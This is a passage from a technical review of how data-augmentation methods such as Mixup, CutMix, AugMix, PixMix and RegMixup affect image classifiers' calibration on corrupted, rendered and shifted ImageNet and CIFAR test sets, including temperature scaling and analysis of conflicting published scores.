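AugMix's level curve is at least partly like B's, since its accuracy fell without its calibration getting much worse. PixMix both lost less accuracy than the baseline and became less confident as its accuracy fell. Between clean images and ImageNet-C-bar, its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 55.7%, a smaller drop than the baseline's 37 points. PixMix's RMS errors imply that its mean confidence was at least 73.8% on clean images and at most 61.5% on ImageNet-C-bar, so it fell by at least 12 points. If both networks were as overconfident as their RMS errors allow, mean confidence fell by about 22 points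 for the baseline and 20 for PixMix. In that case, PixMix's confidence fell no faster than the baseline's, and its calibration advantage came from losing less accuracy.

The two papers report different results for AugMix. In the AugMix paper, its calibration error stayed nearly level as corruption grew more severe, but in the PixMix paper it rose from 4.5% on clean images to 9.2% on ImageNet-C. For the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network from scratch for 180 epochs and included the Jensen-Shannon term. For the PixMix paper, they left that term out and fine-tuned a pretrained network for 90 epochs. Omitting the term is a plausible cause of the difference, because the term can counteract overconfidence, but no published test has changed only that term and measured calibration on ImageNet-C. Until such a test is done, there is little reason to expect AugMix's calibration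 error to stay level without the term.

### A second comparison on ImageNet-C

In *IPMix*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) compared the same four methods with their own, which keeps each image's original label and mixes fractals into the whole image or patches of it. They also used a pretrained ResNet-50 and measured RMS calibration error on ImageNet-C.

| Training | PixMix paper | Gain | IPMix paper | Gain |
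|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | | 12.0 | |
| Mixup | 7.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| CutMix | 9.1 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| AugMix | 9.2 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| PixMix | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

In both the PixMix and IPMix papers, all four methods beat the baseline, and PixMix did best of the four. Mixup was second in the PixMix paper but third in the IPMix paper, behind AugMix, and its gain was little more than half as large.

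Several differences in training could have caused this. Huang and colleagues trained for 180 epochs in batches of 256 images, compared with 90 epochs and batches of 512 in the PixMix paper. They set α to 0.2 for both Mixup and CutMix. The PixMix paper gives no α for either method in its description of ImageNet training. If that training used a larger α, its Mixup labels were softer, which would lower confidence further and could explain the larger gain under corruption.

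AugMix may also have differed. In the IPMix paper, its classification error on ImageNet-C was 68.5% of AlexNet's, close to the 68.4% that full AugMix reached in the AugMix paper and below the 71.0% in the PixMix paper. This suggests that Huang and colleagues kept the Jensen-Shannon term. But their timings suggest they dropped it, since AugMix took only 27% longer per epoch than standard training with an 18-layer ResNet, and the term would normally add more time than that.

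The IPMix paper may have swapped the ImageNet-C classification errors for Mixup and Cutout. It reports 76.5% of AlexNet's error for Mixup and 73.1% for Cutout, whereas the PixMix paper reports 72.7% for Mixup and 76.9% for Cutout. Both papers report fewer errors with Mixup than with Cutout on ImageNet-C-bar, which also suggests a swap. The calibration scores show no sign of one.

The two papers also report the same error rates on clean images, to one decimal place, for the baseline, Mixup, Cutout and CutMix. This would be surprising if Huang and colleagues had retrained the last three for twice as long. The comparisons may therefore share some networks or figures, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate tests.

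Neither paper reports how much the scores in the table vary across repeated runs. Huang and colleagues do report this for versions of IPMix with a component removed, whose calibration errors on ImageNet-C varied by 0.11 to 0.13 points. If the other methods vary as little, chance cannot explain the 2-point difference between the papers' Mixup scores, and the training setup matters more than the random seed. But the difference between PixMix (7.2%) and IPMix (7.1%) is too small to rank them. Runs that start from the same pretrained network probably vary less than runs from scratch, so the spread may be larger in other setups.

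The IPMix paper does not report calibration on clean ImageNet images or on ImageNet-C-bar. It therefore cannot confirm that Mixup and CutMix failed to improve calibration on clean images, or that PixMix improved it by 14.9 points on ImageNet-C-bar. It does confirm PixMix's large accuracy gain on ImageNet-C-bar, where classification error fell from 60.2% to 47.1%.

### Differences between types of corruption

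The PixMix paper breaks down classification error by corruption, but not calibration error. Averaged over the four groups in ImageNet-C, the errors as a percentage of AlexNet's are:

| Group | Baseline | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 79.3 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 52.0 |
| Blur | 82.5 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| Weather | 72.3 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| Digital | 79.3 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |

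PixMix's advantage is largest on noise, but AugMix did better on blur. PixMix's average alone is therefore not a good reason to choose it when blurred images are expected, for instance from a moving camera. CutMix is missing from the table because its row in the paper repeats the baseline's numbers for every corruption, apparently by mistake. That row averages 78.3, while the paper reports 77.8 for CutMix elsewhere.

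A later test of Mixup shows the same weakness on blur. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one trained using an automatically tuned version of Mixup. The average error rate over the 15 corruptions fell from 60.8% to 53.9% with Mixup. It fell by 16 or 17 points on each kind of noise, 13 on low contrast and 11 on frost. It did not change on frosted-glass blur or elastic distortion, and it rose by a point on defocus blur. The Mixup network was 79.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 77.3% for Mixup in the PixMix paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to these gains.

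Calibration may not follow the same pattern as accuracy. *CRS-Bench* (2026) compared how much calibration and discrimination (the ability to rank the right class above the wrong ones) worsened when medical images were corrupted. Across 43 combinations of network, data and corruption, the correlation between the two losses was 0.63, so one explained only about 40% of the variation in the other. On skin images, two networks still discriminated well while their ECE rose by 9 and 11 points.

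A corruption can also lower a network's confidence so much that it rarely gives a definite answer. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) measured this on ImageNet-C with conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes rather than a single one. A class enters the set if its score passes a threshold. The threshold is calibrated on held-out images so that the set contains the correct class in a chosen share of cases, and here those images were clean. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two outcomes.

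| Corruption | Severity | Set contains correct class | Set is empty | Set has only wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Defocus blur | 3 | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, the prediction set was usually empty and almost never contained the correct class. Sets with only wrong classes were less common than at severity 3, whereas under changed brightness they became more common as severity rose. These figures show that two corruptions with the same severity number can affect a network's confidence in very different ways, but they do not measure calibration error or compare augmentations.

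### Newer networks

The ImageNet comparisons of all four methods date from 2021 and 2023 and use a ResNet-50. Later papers on mixing do not always measure calibration and corruption together. For example, *InstructMixup* (2026) reports accuracy on ImageNet images corrupted by noise but measures ECE on CIFAR-100.

Huang and colleagues also tried the four methods on a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on CIFAR-100, and the calibration scores appear to be for clean images. PixMix lowered RMS calibration error from 14.8% to 4.9%, the best result of the four, but raised classification error from 40.1% to 48.7%. By contrast, it had slightly improved accuracy on clean images with ResNet-type networks.

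The baseline can behave differently in newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six pretrained networks on ImageNet-C, using 19 corruptions at five severities and ECE with 15 bins of equal size. As severity increased, ECE rose for a ResNet-50 and two earlier transformers but fell for the newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, even though they made more mistakes at higher severities.

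The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of these images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an earlier transformer with 81.8% accuracy. Corruption lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed, as it probably did for Mixup networks on CIFAR-10. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

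Hekler and colleagues list data augmentation, architecture, pretraining and other training choices as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they did not test these separately. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with classification error under corruption. They conclude that the ImageNet curves fall because of how the networks were trained, especially their pretraining on large collections of similar images, and not because of the architecture.

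Mixup and CutMix seem to lower a ResNet-50's confidence. If they did the same to ConvNeXt, which is already underconfident, they would probably worsen its calibration on clean and mildly corrupted images, and perhaps on severely corrupted ones too. An augmentation that raised accuracy without raising confidence would also widen the gap between the two. The calibration gains measured on a ResNet-50 could therefore shrink or turn into losses on an underconfident network, so each augmented network needs a baseline with the same architecture and pretraining.

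## Testing on renditions, sketches and other changes that are not corruptions

Published calibration results for Mixup and CutMix contradict each other on images such as cartoons and toys. These differ from a photograph of the same animal in shape, colour and texture at once, whereas a corruption damages a photograph without changing its subject or style.

Three papers measured the RMS calibration error of ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. The PixMix paper (Hendrycks and colleagues) and the IPMix paper (Huang and colleagues) describe fine-tuning a pretrained network with each augmentation. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) tested publicly available networks. The table gives errors in percent.

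| Training | PixMix paper | IPMix paper | NoisyMix paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Mixup | 44.6 | 41.7 | 17.5 |
| CutMix | 43.5 | 44.2 | 13.6 |
| AugMix | 13.2 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| PixMix | 11.0 | 12.3 | |
| Cutout | 14.6 | 19.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 12.6 | | 19.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 16.2 | | 16.2 |

Mixup and CutMix more than double the baseline's error in the PixMix and IPMix papers but lower it in the NoisyMix paper. The differences between papers reach 27 points for Mixup and 31 for CutMix, compared with 5 for Cutout and 7 for AutoAugment. Separately trained networks might explain the two smaller differences.

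### What an error of 44.6% implies

RMS error does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but few patterns of confidence could produce a score this high. The Mixup network in the PixMix paper classified 37.7% of the renditions correctly.

Suppose it was underconfident. Confidence cannot fall below zero, so the gap in any bin is at most that bin's accuracy. If accuracy were 37.7% in every bin, even zero confidence would give an RMS error of only 37.7%. A higher score also requires accuracy to vary between bins. With zero confidence throughout,

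(RMS error)² = (overall accuracy)² + variance of accuracy between bins.

Here the variance would have to be 0.446² − 0.377² = 0.057, a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The network's confidences would have to be close to zero on every image, yet still separate likely successes from likely failures.

If it was instead overconfident by a similar amount on every prediction, its mean confidence was about 82% (37.7 + 44.6) on images that it mostly got wrong.

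Uneven gaps could have a smaller average, but that average must still be at least 0.199, because no gap exceeds 1 and so no squared gap exceeds the gap itself. Mean confidence was therefore below 18% or above 57% if all the errors ran in the same direction.

The same network had an RMS calibration error of 7.3% on ImageNet-C. Its error relative to AlexNet implies an accuracy of about 43%, so its mean confidence on corrupted photographs was between roughly 35% and 50%. Under either explanation for ImageNet-R, its confidence would have to differ sharply between corrupted photographs and renditions, although its accuracy was similar on both. The baseline's confidence does not differ sharply between the two sets.

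### Possible causes of the conflict

The baseline scores 19.7% in both the PixMix and NoisyMix papers, and the network trained on Stylized ImageNet scores 16.2% in both. The two papers therefore probably used the same bins and treated the outputs the same way, at least for these networks. Different bins would in any case change a score by only a few points, which is too little to explain a difference of 27 points.

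How a tester handles the outputs could matter more. TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-R numbers its labels from 0 to 999, as in ImageNet, so a tester must select the 200 relevant outputs. Selecting them before softmax gives higher confidence than selecting them afterwards, but the predicted class is the same, so two testers can get the same accuracy even if they made different choices.

Mixup and CutMix might spread more probability over irrelevant classes than ordinary training does. Dropping those classes before softmax would then raise their confidence more. But the 800 irrelevant classes would have to hold about 45% of the probability for this to lift confidence from 45% to 82%. If both groups handled Mixup the same way they handled the baseline, this spreading would explain the conflict only if their Mixup networks also differed greatly.

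The networks were not all the same. The CutMix network in the NoisyMix paper misclassified 21.4% of clean ImageNet images, the figure that Yun and colleagues reported for CutMix, while the one in the PixMix paper misclassified 22.9%. But the two papers' networks had similar accuracies on ImageNet-R, at 34.8% and 33.5% for CutMix and 39.6% and 37.7% for Mixup. Fine-tuning can change confidence without changing accuracy much, but such a large change in confidence should also appear on ImageNet-C, where the two disputed networks in the PixMix paper were better calibrated than the baseline.

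Huang and colleagues set the mixing strength α to 0.2 for both methods, so the high scores do not require strong mixing. The other two papers do not state the α used for their ImageNet networks, so a difference in mixing strength could still contribute.

On ImageNet-R, repeated runs of versions of IPMix with a component removed varied by only 0.08 to 0.13 points. Even if Mixup varied a hundred times as much, a difference of 27 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

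**Applying softmax twice.** This can happen when a network's code already ends in softmax and the test code adds another. The second softmax then receives probabilities between 0 and 1 in place of logits. With 200 outputs, the highest confidence it can give is

e/(e + 199) = 1.3%,

even if the network was certain. The predicted class stays the same, and predictions that were more confident before generally remain so. The result is a network with nearly zero confidence whose bins still differ widely in accuracy. At 37.7% accuracy, and with a standard deviation of 25 points between bins, its RMS error would be about 45%.

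Of these causes, a double softmax would produce scores closest in size to the disputed ones. It would have to affect only Mixup and CutMix, because the other methods in the same tables have ordinary scores. That could have happened if those two networks came from separate code, but no published evidence shows that it did.

The IPMix paper's results on ImageNet-A, the photographs selected to defeat a ResNet-50, are also evidence against a double softmax, which would push confidence close to zero. Mixup's accuracy there was 5.2% and its RMS calibration error was 49.3%. A network with that accuracy and zero confidence could have an RMS error of at most √0.052, or 23%, so Mixup's confidence cannot have been near zero. A double softmax could therefore explain the paper's ImageNet-R score only if Huang and colleagues processed the two test sets differently.

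Real overconfidence does not fit these results well either. Mixup's mean confidence on ImageNet-A was at most 5.2 + 49.3 = 54.5%. If it was evenly overconfident on ImageNet-R, its mean confidence there was about 79%. The upper limits on the baseline's mean confidence are much closer together, at 49% on ImageNet-A and 56% on ImageNet-R.

The released materials do not resolve the conflict, and its cause is unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues published a program for testing on ImageNet-R in their code repository, whose description lists ImageNet weights only for networks trained with PixMix.

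The NoisyMix paper's scores fit better with Mixup's and CutMix's good calibration on ImageNet-C. The other two papers report matching error rates on clean images, so they may share networks or figures and not be independent evidence against those scores. Anyone with a Mixup network can check its mean confidence on ImageNet-R. A value near 1% would point to a double softmax, and one near 80% to real overconfidence.

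### Calibration and ranking in the NoisyMix paper

If the NoisyMix paper's scores are right, Mixup and CutMix improved calibration in different ways. Mixup raised accuracy from 36.2% to 39.6% and lowered RMS calibration error by 2.2 points, so its higher accuracy could explain the whole reduction. CutMix lowered accuracy to 34.8% but reduced the error by 6.1 points. If the baseline was overconfident, CutMix must have done this by lowering confidence.

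Erichson and colleagues also reported the area under the response rate accuracy curve (AURRA). *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* explains how to compute it:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence.
2. Keep a fraction p of them, starting with the most confident, and compute their accuracy.
3. Repeat this for different values of p and take the area under the resulting curve.

The measure is high if a network is accurate and gives its correct answers more confidence than its mistakes. It uses the confidences only to rank the answers, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

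| Training | RMS error | AURRA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| Mixup | 17.5% | 68.6% |
| CutMix | 13.6% | 63.2% |
| Manifold Mixup | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.8% | 68.8% |
| AugMix | 14.5% | 70.1% |
| NoisyMix | 3.9% | 74.8% |

Manifold Mixup blends a network's internal features as well as images, and Puzzle Mix selects which parts of two images to combine. CutMix had a lower RMS error than Mixup, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to its accuracy, but it had a lower AURRA than the baseline. Mixup would work better in a system that answers only when its confidence is high and passes the other images to a person.

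NoisyMix and Manifold Mixup have RMS errors small enough to arise by chance. With 100 predictions per bin, a perfectly calibrated network with NoisyMix's accuracy of 45.7% could have a noise floor of up to √(0.457 × 0.543/100), or 5.0%. Their lead over the other methods is much too large to come from noise, but the 1.1-point difference between them is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

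### AugMix and PixMix on ImageNet-R

Results for the label-preserving methods are much more consistent across papers. AugMix reduced RMS error by 6.5 points in the PixMix paper, 6.8 in the IPMix paper and 5.2 in the NoisyMix paper. PixMix reduced it by 8.7 and 7.6 points in the two papers that tested it.

These gains need not have the same source. As before, accuracy plus RMS error gives the highest possible mean confidence.

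| Network | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.2% | 19.7% | 55.9% |
| AugMix (PixMix paper) | 38.3% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| AugMix (NoisyMix paper) | 41.0% | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| PixMix (PixMix paper) | 39.9% | 11.0% | 50.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 41.5% | 16.2% | 57.7% |

On ImageNet-R, PixMix raised accuracy by 3.7 points and, if the networks were equally overconfident at every confidence level, lowered mean confidence by about 5 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, by contrast, higher accuracy alone could explain its entire calibration gain. The fractals that PixMix mixes into training images resemble ImageNet-C-bar's overlaid patterns more than they resemble cartoons or sculptures, so the smaller accuracy gain on ImageNet-R is unsurprising.

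The two AugMix networks reached similar RMS errors, apparently for different reasons. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues left out the Jensen-Shannon term and accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, so most of the calibration gain probably came from lower confidence. The AugMix network in the NoisyMix paper gained 4.8 points of accuracy, nearly as much as its 5.2-point calibration gain. It was probably trained with the Jensen-Shannon term, since its predictions changed much less often between slightly altered versions of an image. Its flip rate was 37.6% of AlexNet's, compared with 52.7% for the version in the PixMix paper.

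In the PixMix paper, training on Stylized ImageNet gave higher accuracy on ImageNet-R than AugMix or PixMix, but a worse calibration error. The repainted images in Stylized ImageNet look more like ImageNet-R than AugMix and PixMix training images do. This seems to have helped the network recognise renditions without making it less confident about them.

Huang and colleagues' own method, IPMix, had the lowest error in their comparison, at 7.0%. Removing either its patch-level or whole-image mixing raised the error to 7.4%, and removing its ordinary image operations raised it to 8.1%, so no single component accounts for most of the gain.

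### Why errors on ImageNet-A are so high

The IPMix paper also gives RMS errors for all its methods on ImageNet-A.

| Training | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.2% | 47.0% | 49.2% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| CutMix | 7.2% | 48.0% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 4.7% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| AugMix | 3.8% | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| AugMax | 3.9% | 44.7% | 48.6% |
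| PixMix | 5.9% | 44.0% | 49.9% |
| IPMix | 6.6% | 30.0% | 36.6% |

AugMax is a version of AugMix that searches for harmful mixtures. Apart from IPMix, every method is within 4 points of the baseline.

The way ImageNet-A's images were selected would make even a perfectly calibrated network look overconfident. Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 photographs a confidence of 80% and classifies 800 correctly, so it is calibrated on the whole collection. If a tester keeps only the 200 mistakes, confidence is still 80% but accuracy is zero, so the signed gap is +80 points. ImageNet-A was filtered in this way, so a high calibration error on it is expected and does not show how well the probabilities would match accuracy on unselected photographs.

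The filter also affects comparisons between methods because it used an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and the baseline shares more of that network's mistakes than a network trained differently would. Part of CutMix's accuracy gain from 2.2% to 7.2% may therefore come from making different mistakes rather than fewer. With accuracy this low, the RMS errors suggest that AugMix and PixMix were slightly less confident in their wrong answers than the baseline, and that IPMix was much less confident.

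According to TensorFlow's catalogue, ImageNet-R also keeps only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify. The ResNet-50 used here classifies 36% of them correctly, so that cannot be strictly true for this model. If the collectors applied a weaker filter, it would exaggerate overconfidence on ImageNet-R too.

### Whether gains on corruptions carry over

An augmentation can improve calibration on corrupted images without improving it under other kinds of change. The PixMix paper reports RMS calibration errors on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for several other augmentations. The table shows how much each one improves on the baseline, in percentage points, and omits the disputed scores for Mixup and CutMix.

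| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| AutoAugment | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| EDSR | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Noise2Net | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| ANT | 1.7 | −3.2 |
| Cutout | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Speckle noise | 0.4 | −1.2 |

EDSR and Noise2Net distort training images by passing them through a second network with noisy weights. ANT and speckle noise add noise directly to the pixels.

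The correlation between the two columns is 0.60, so gains on corruptions somewhat predict gains on renditions. ANT is the clearest exception. It improved calibration on ImageNet-C, where three of the fifteen corruptions are noise, but worsened it on ImageNet-R, even though accuracy there rose by 2.8 points. If the baseline was overconfident on ImageNet-R, ANT must have made the network even more confident.

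Hendrycks and colleagues also tested two versions of adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. Including these versions lowers the correlation to 0.35. The two versions had RMS calibration errors of 10.2% and 10.7% on ImageNet-R, slightly lower than PixMix's 11.0%. But they misclassified 45.5% and 37.2% of clean images, compared with 23.9% for the baseline, so few users would choose them for their calibration.

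Accuracy gains are also smaller on renditions than on corruptions. In the NoisyMix paper, Mixup raised accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-C and 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and AugMix raised it by 9.1 and 4.8. CutMix gained 1.8 points on ImageNet-C and lost 1.4 on ImageNet-R.

Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects taken from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The table shows the gains on these datasets alongside those on ImageNet-C-bar, in percentage points.

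| Training | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| CutMix | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 5.9 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| PixMix | 13.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Mixup and AugMix gained about the same on ImageNet-C-bar, but only AugMix helped much with sketches. PixMix gained 13.1 points on the artificial corruptions and 1.2 on ObjectNet. Some of the small differences may be due to chance. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about half a point, which is larger than Mixup's gain there.

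These figures do not measure calibration, but if confidence is unchanged, an accuracy gain of 1 or 2 points can reduce an overconfident network's signed gap by only 1 or 2 points. Any larger improvement on new photographs would have to come from lower confidence, which helps only if the network was already overconfident on them. ImageNet-V2 is close to the original data, so a Mixup network that is underconfident on clean images could well be underconfident there too.

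The calibration scores for renditions and selected photographs come from papers published from 2021 to 2023 and from a single architecture. More recent work gives reason to test confidence on unfamiliar images separately from accuracy. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (Xiong, 2025) examined the training recipes of torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks. Some augmentations in those recipes made networks worse at recognising images from outside the training data, and correcting them improved detection while keeping performance on ordinary images strong. Detecting unfamiliar images differs from giving calibrated probabilities for known classes, but both depend on how confidence responds when the images change.

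## Rescaling confidence before crediting the augmentation

Most of the calibration gains in the preceding sections were measured on networks without temperature scaling. This favours Mixup and CutMix, whose soft labels lower confidence during training. Temperature scaling can make a similar correction to an overconfident baseline after training, by fitting a single number. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting a separate temperature for each network, including the baseline, on clean held-out images before comparing calibration under shift.

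An invented two-class example shows how much rescaling confidence can matter. The baseline's winning logit leads by 4 on every clean image and by 3 on every shifted image, and Mixup only halves these leads. Both networks classify 95% of clean images and 75% of shifted images correctly.

| Network | Temperature | Clean confidence | Clean gap | Shifted confidence | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
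| Baseline, unscaled | 1 | 98% | +3 | 95% | +20 |
| Mixup, unscaled | 1 | 88% | −7 | 82% | +7 |
| Baseline, scaled | 1.36 | 95% | 0 | 90% | +15 |
| Mixup, scaled | 0.68 | 95% | 0 | 90% | +15 |

Mixup looks 13 points better under shift before scaling, but the two networks are identical after it. A user who deploys the network as it is does benefit from Mixup, but dividing the baseline's logits by 2 would have given the same result without retraining. If a Mixup network is still better after scaling, Mixup must have changed something other than the scale of the logits, such as accuracy or the way confidence varies between images.

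### How RegMixup works

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, report calibration both before and after temperature scaling. Their own method, RegMixup, adds the Mixup penalty to the ordinary one instead of replacing it:

loss = CE(p(x_i), y_i) + η·CE(p(x), y).

Here x_i is an unblended training image and y_i is its hard label, while x is a Mixup blend and y is its soft label. CE is the cross-entropy loss, p denotes the network's predicted probabilities, and η is a weight, normally 1.

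Pinto and colleagues argued that a network using standard Mixup is almost never trained on an unblended image, so it learns to give soft probabilities to everything. They also argued that strong blends look unlike test images, so tuning Mixup for accuracy leads to a small α and mostly weak blends. Their method, RegMixup, includes an unblended image in every training step, which made strong blends less harmful. The α that gave the best accuracy was between 0.1 and 0.3 for Mixup and between 10 and 20 for RegMixup. At α = 20, the mixing weight λ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so nearly every blend is close to even.

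One test of RegMixup blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes in 20 proportions and measured how widely each network spread its probabilities. The ordinary network was nearly certain of one class whatever the proportions. The Mixup network was less certain almost everywhere, even on nearly pure images. The RegMixup network was certain near the pure images and uncertain between them. RegMixup took about 1.5 times as long to train as the baseline, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup.

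### Mixup's lead on ImageNet

For the ImageNet tests, Pinto and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 100 epochs, with cropping, flipping and some colour changes for every method. They chose each temperature to minimise ECE on a tenth of the test images, then tested on the rest. The usual procedure instead maximises the likelihood of the correct labels. The table gives AdaECE in percent, before and after scaling.

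| Training | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.90 → 1.81 | 20.48 → 13.56 | 52.30 → 44.90 | 9.58 → 4.13 | 22.94 → 14.48 |
| Mixup | 2.28 → 1.29 | 14.70 → 12.08 | 47.41 → 44.63 | 6.46 → 4.28 | 18.26 → 15.26 |
| RegMixup | 3.06 → 1.37 | 17.42 → 13.30 | 45.65 → 41.18 | 7.34 → 3.38 | 20.85 → 15.35 |
| AugMix | 4.28 → 2.05 | 19.13 → 11.24 | 51.35 → 42.83 | 3.94 → 3.94 | 21.25 → 14.26 |
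| Ensemble of five | 3.61 → 1.38 | 17.32 → 13.55 | 51.64 → 42.88 | 7.94 → 4.02 | 19.35 → 17.32 |

Before scaling, Mixup had lower calibration error than the baseline on all five sets. After scaling, its lead shrank from 5.8 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and from 4.9 to 0.3 on ImageNet-A. Mixup went from 3.1 points better than the baseline to 0.15 worse on ImageNet-V2, and from 4.7 better to 0.8 worse on ImageNet-Sketch. Scaling the baseline, which only requires fitting a single number after training, also gave lower error than unscaled Mixup on every set.

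Mixup's higher accuracy can explain the calibration lead it still had on ImageNet-R after scaling. It classified 39.1% of the renditions correctly, against 36.4% for the baseline, and this 2.6-point difference is larger than the remaining lead. If both scaled networks were overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence was about 51% for Mixup and 50% for the baseline, so Mixup was no longer the less confident network.

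AugMix's lead grew instead, from 1.4 to 2.3 points on ImageNet-R and from 1.0 to 2.1 on ImageNet-A. AugMix keeps the original labels, and its network was still overconfident enough on clean images for scaling to help it a lot. On ImageNet-R, Mixup ranked well ahead of AugMix before scaling, but AugMix ranked first once both were scaled. On ImageNet-Sketch, however, AugMix's lead fell from 1.7 to 0.2 points.

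RegMixup kept a lead over the scaled baseline on every dataset except ImageNet-Sketch. The lead was only 0.3 points on ImageNet-R but 3.7 on ImageNet-A, where its 6.0% accuracy was also the highest of the five methods.

These results also bear on the disagreement between papers about Mixup's calibration on ImageNet-R. Mixup's unscaled error of 14.7% agrees with the NoisyMix paper, in which Mixup lowered calibration error, and not with the PixMix and IPMix papers, which report RMS errors above 40%. At similar accuracy, the choice of calibration score cannot plausibly explain such a large difference.

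### What the fitted temperatures show

A temperature above 1 means that the network was overconfident on the held-out clean images, and one below 1 means that it was underconfident. Pinto and colleagues list the temperatures they used:

| Training | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
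| Mixup | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| RegMixup | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.14 |

On ImageNet, the scaling temperature was 1.19 for the baseline and 1.06 for Mixup with weak mixing (α = 0.1). In a two-class problem, these temperatures would lower a confidence of 90% to 86% and 89%, respectively. Scaling therefore corrected the baseline much more than it corrected Mixup, whose soft labels had already removed part of the overconfidence.

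On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet trained with Mixup was underconfident. Its temperature was 0.73, which raises a confidence of 90% to 95%. Both CIFAR datasets used an α of 0.3, but the CIFAR-100 networks were overconfident, so mixing strength alone does not explain the underconfidence. The difficulty of the dataset probably matters too. The CIFAR-10 network classified 97% of clean images correctly, so it needed very high confidence to be calibrated, which soft labels discourage. The CIFAR-100 network classified 83% correctly and could be calibrated at a lower confidence.

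### Results on shifted CIFAR images

On the CIFAR sets, Mixup kept more of its lead in some cases and lost all of it in others. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, representing a mild, natural shift. The cells again show AdaECE in percent, before and after scaling.

| Test set | Network | Baseline | Mixup | RegMixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wide ResNet | 15.92 → 12.62 | 7.93 → 7.93 | 8.36 → 9.08 | 5.77 → 4.56 |
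| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 17.30 → 12.29 | 11.35 → 10.75 | 11.51 → 11.37 | |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wide ResNet | 17.38 → 9.94 | 16.54 → 10.45 | 10.49 → 7.93 | 13.67 → 12.15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50 | 25.17 → 19.76 | 21.52 → 12.63 | 13.68 → 11.47 | |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Wide ResNet | 6.00 → 4.13 | 7.22 → 4.39 | 3.02 → 2.57 | 4.10 → 3.23 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | ResNet-50 | 7.39 → 4.36 | 4.05 → 5.72 | 4.15 → 2.89 | |
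| CIFAR-10.2 | Wide ResNet | 11.00 → 8.81 | 6.58 → 7.44 | 7.03 → 6.83 | 9.61 → 8.33 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | ResNet-50 | 12.24 → 8.89 | 7.72 → 10.59 | 8.23 → 6.74 | |

Mixup beat the baseline in seven of the eight rows before scaling and in four afterward. After scaling, it still led by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10-C with the Wide ResNet, where its accuracy was 5.1 points higher. With the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C, scaling increased its lead from 3.7 to 7.1 points.

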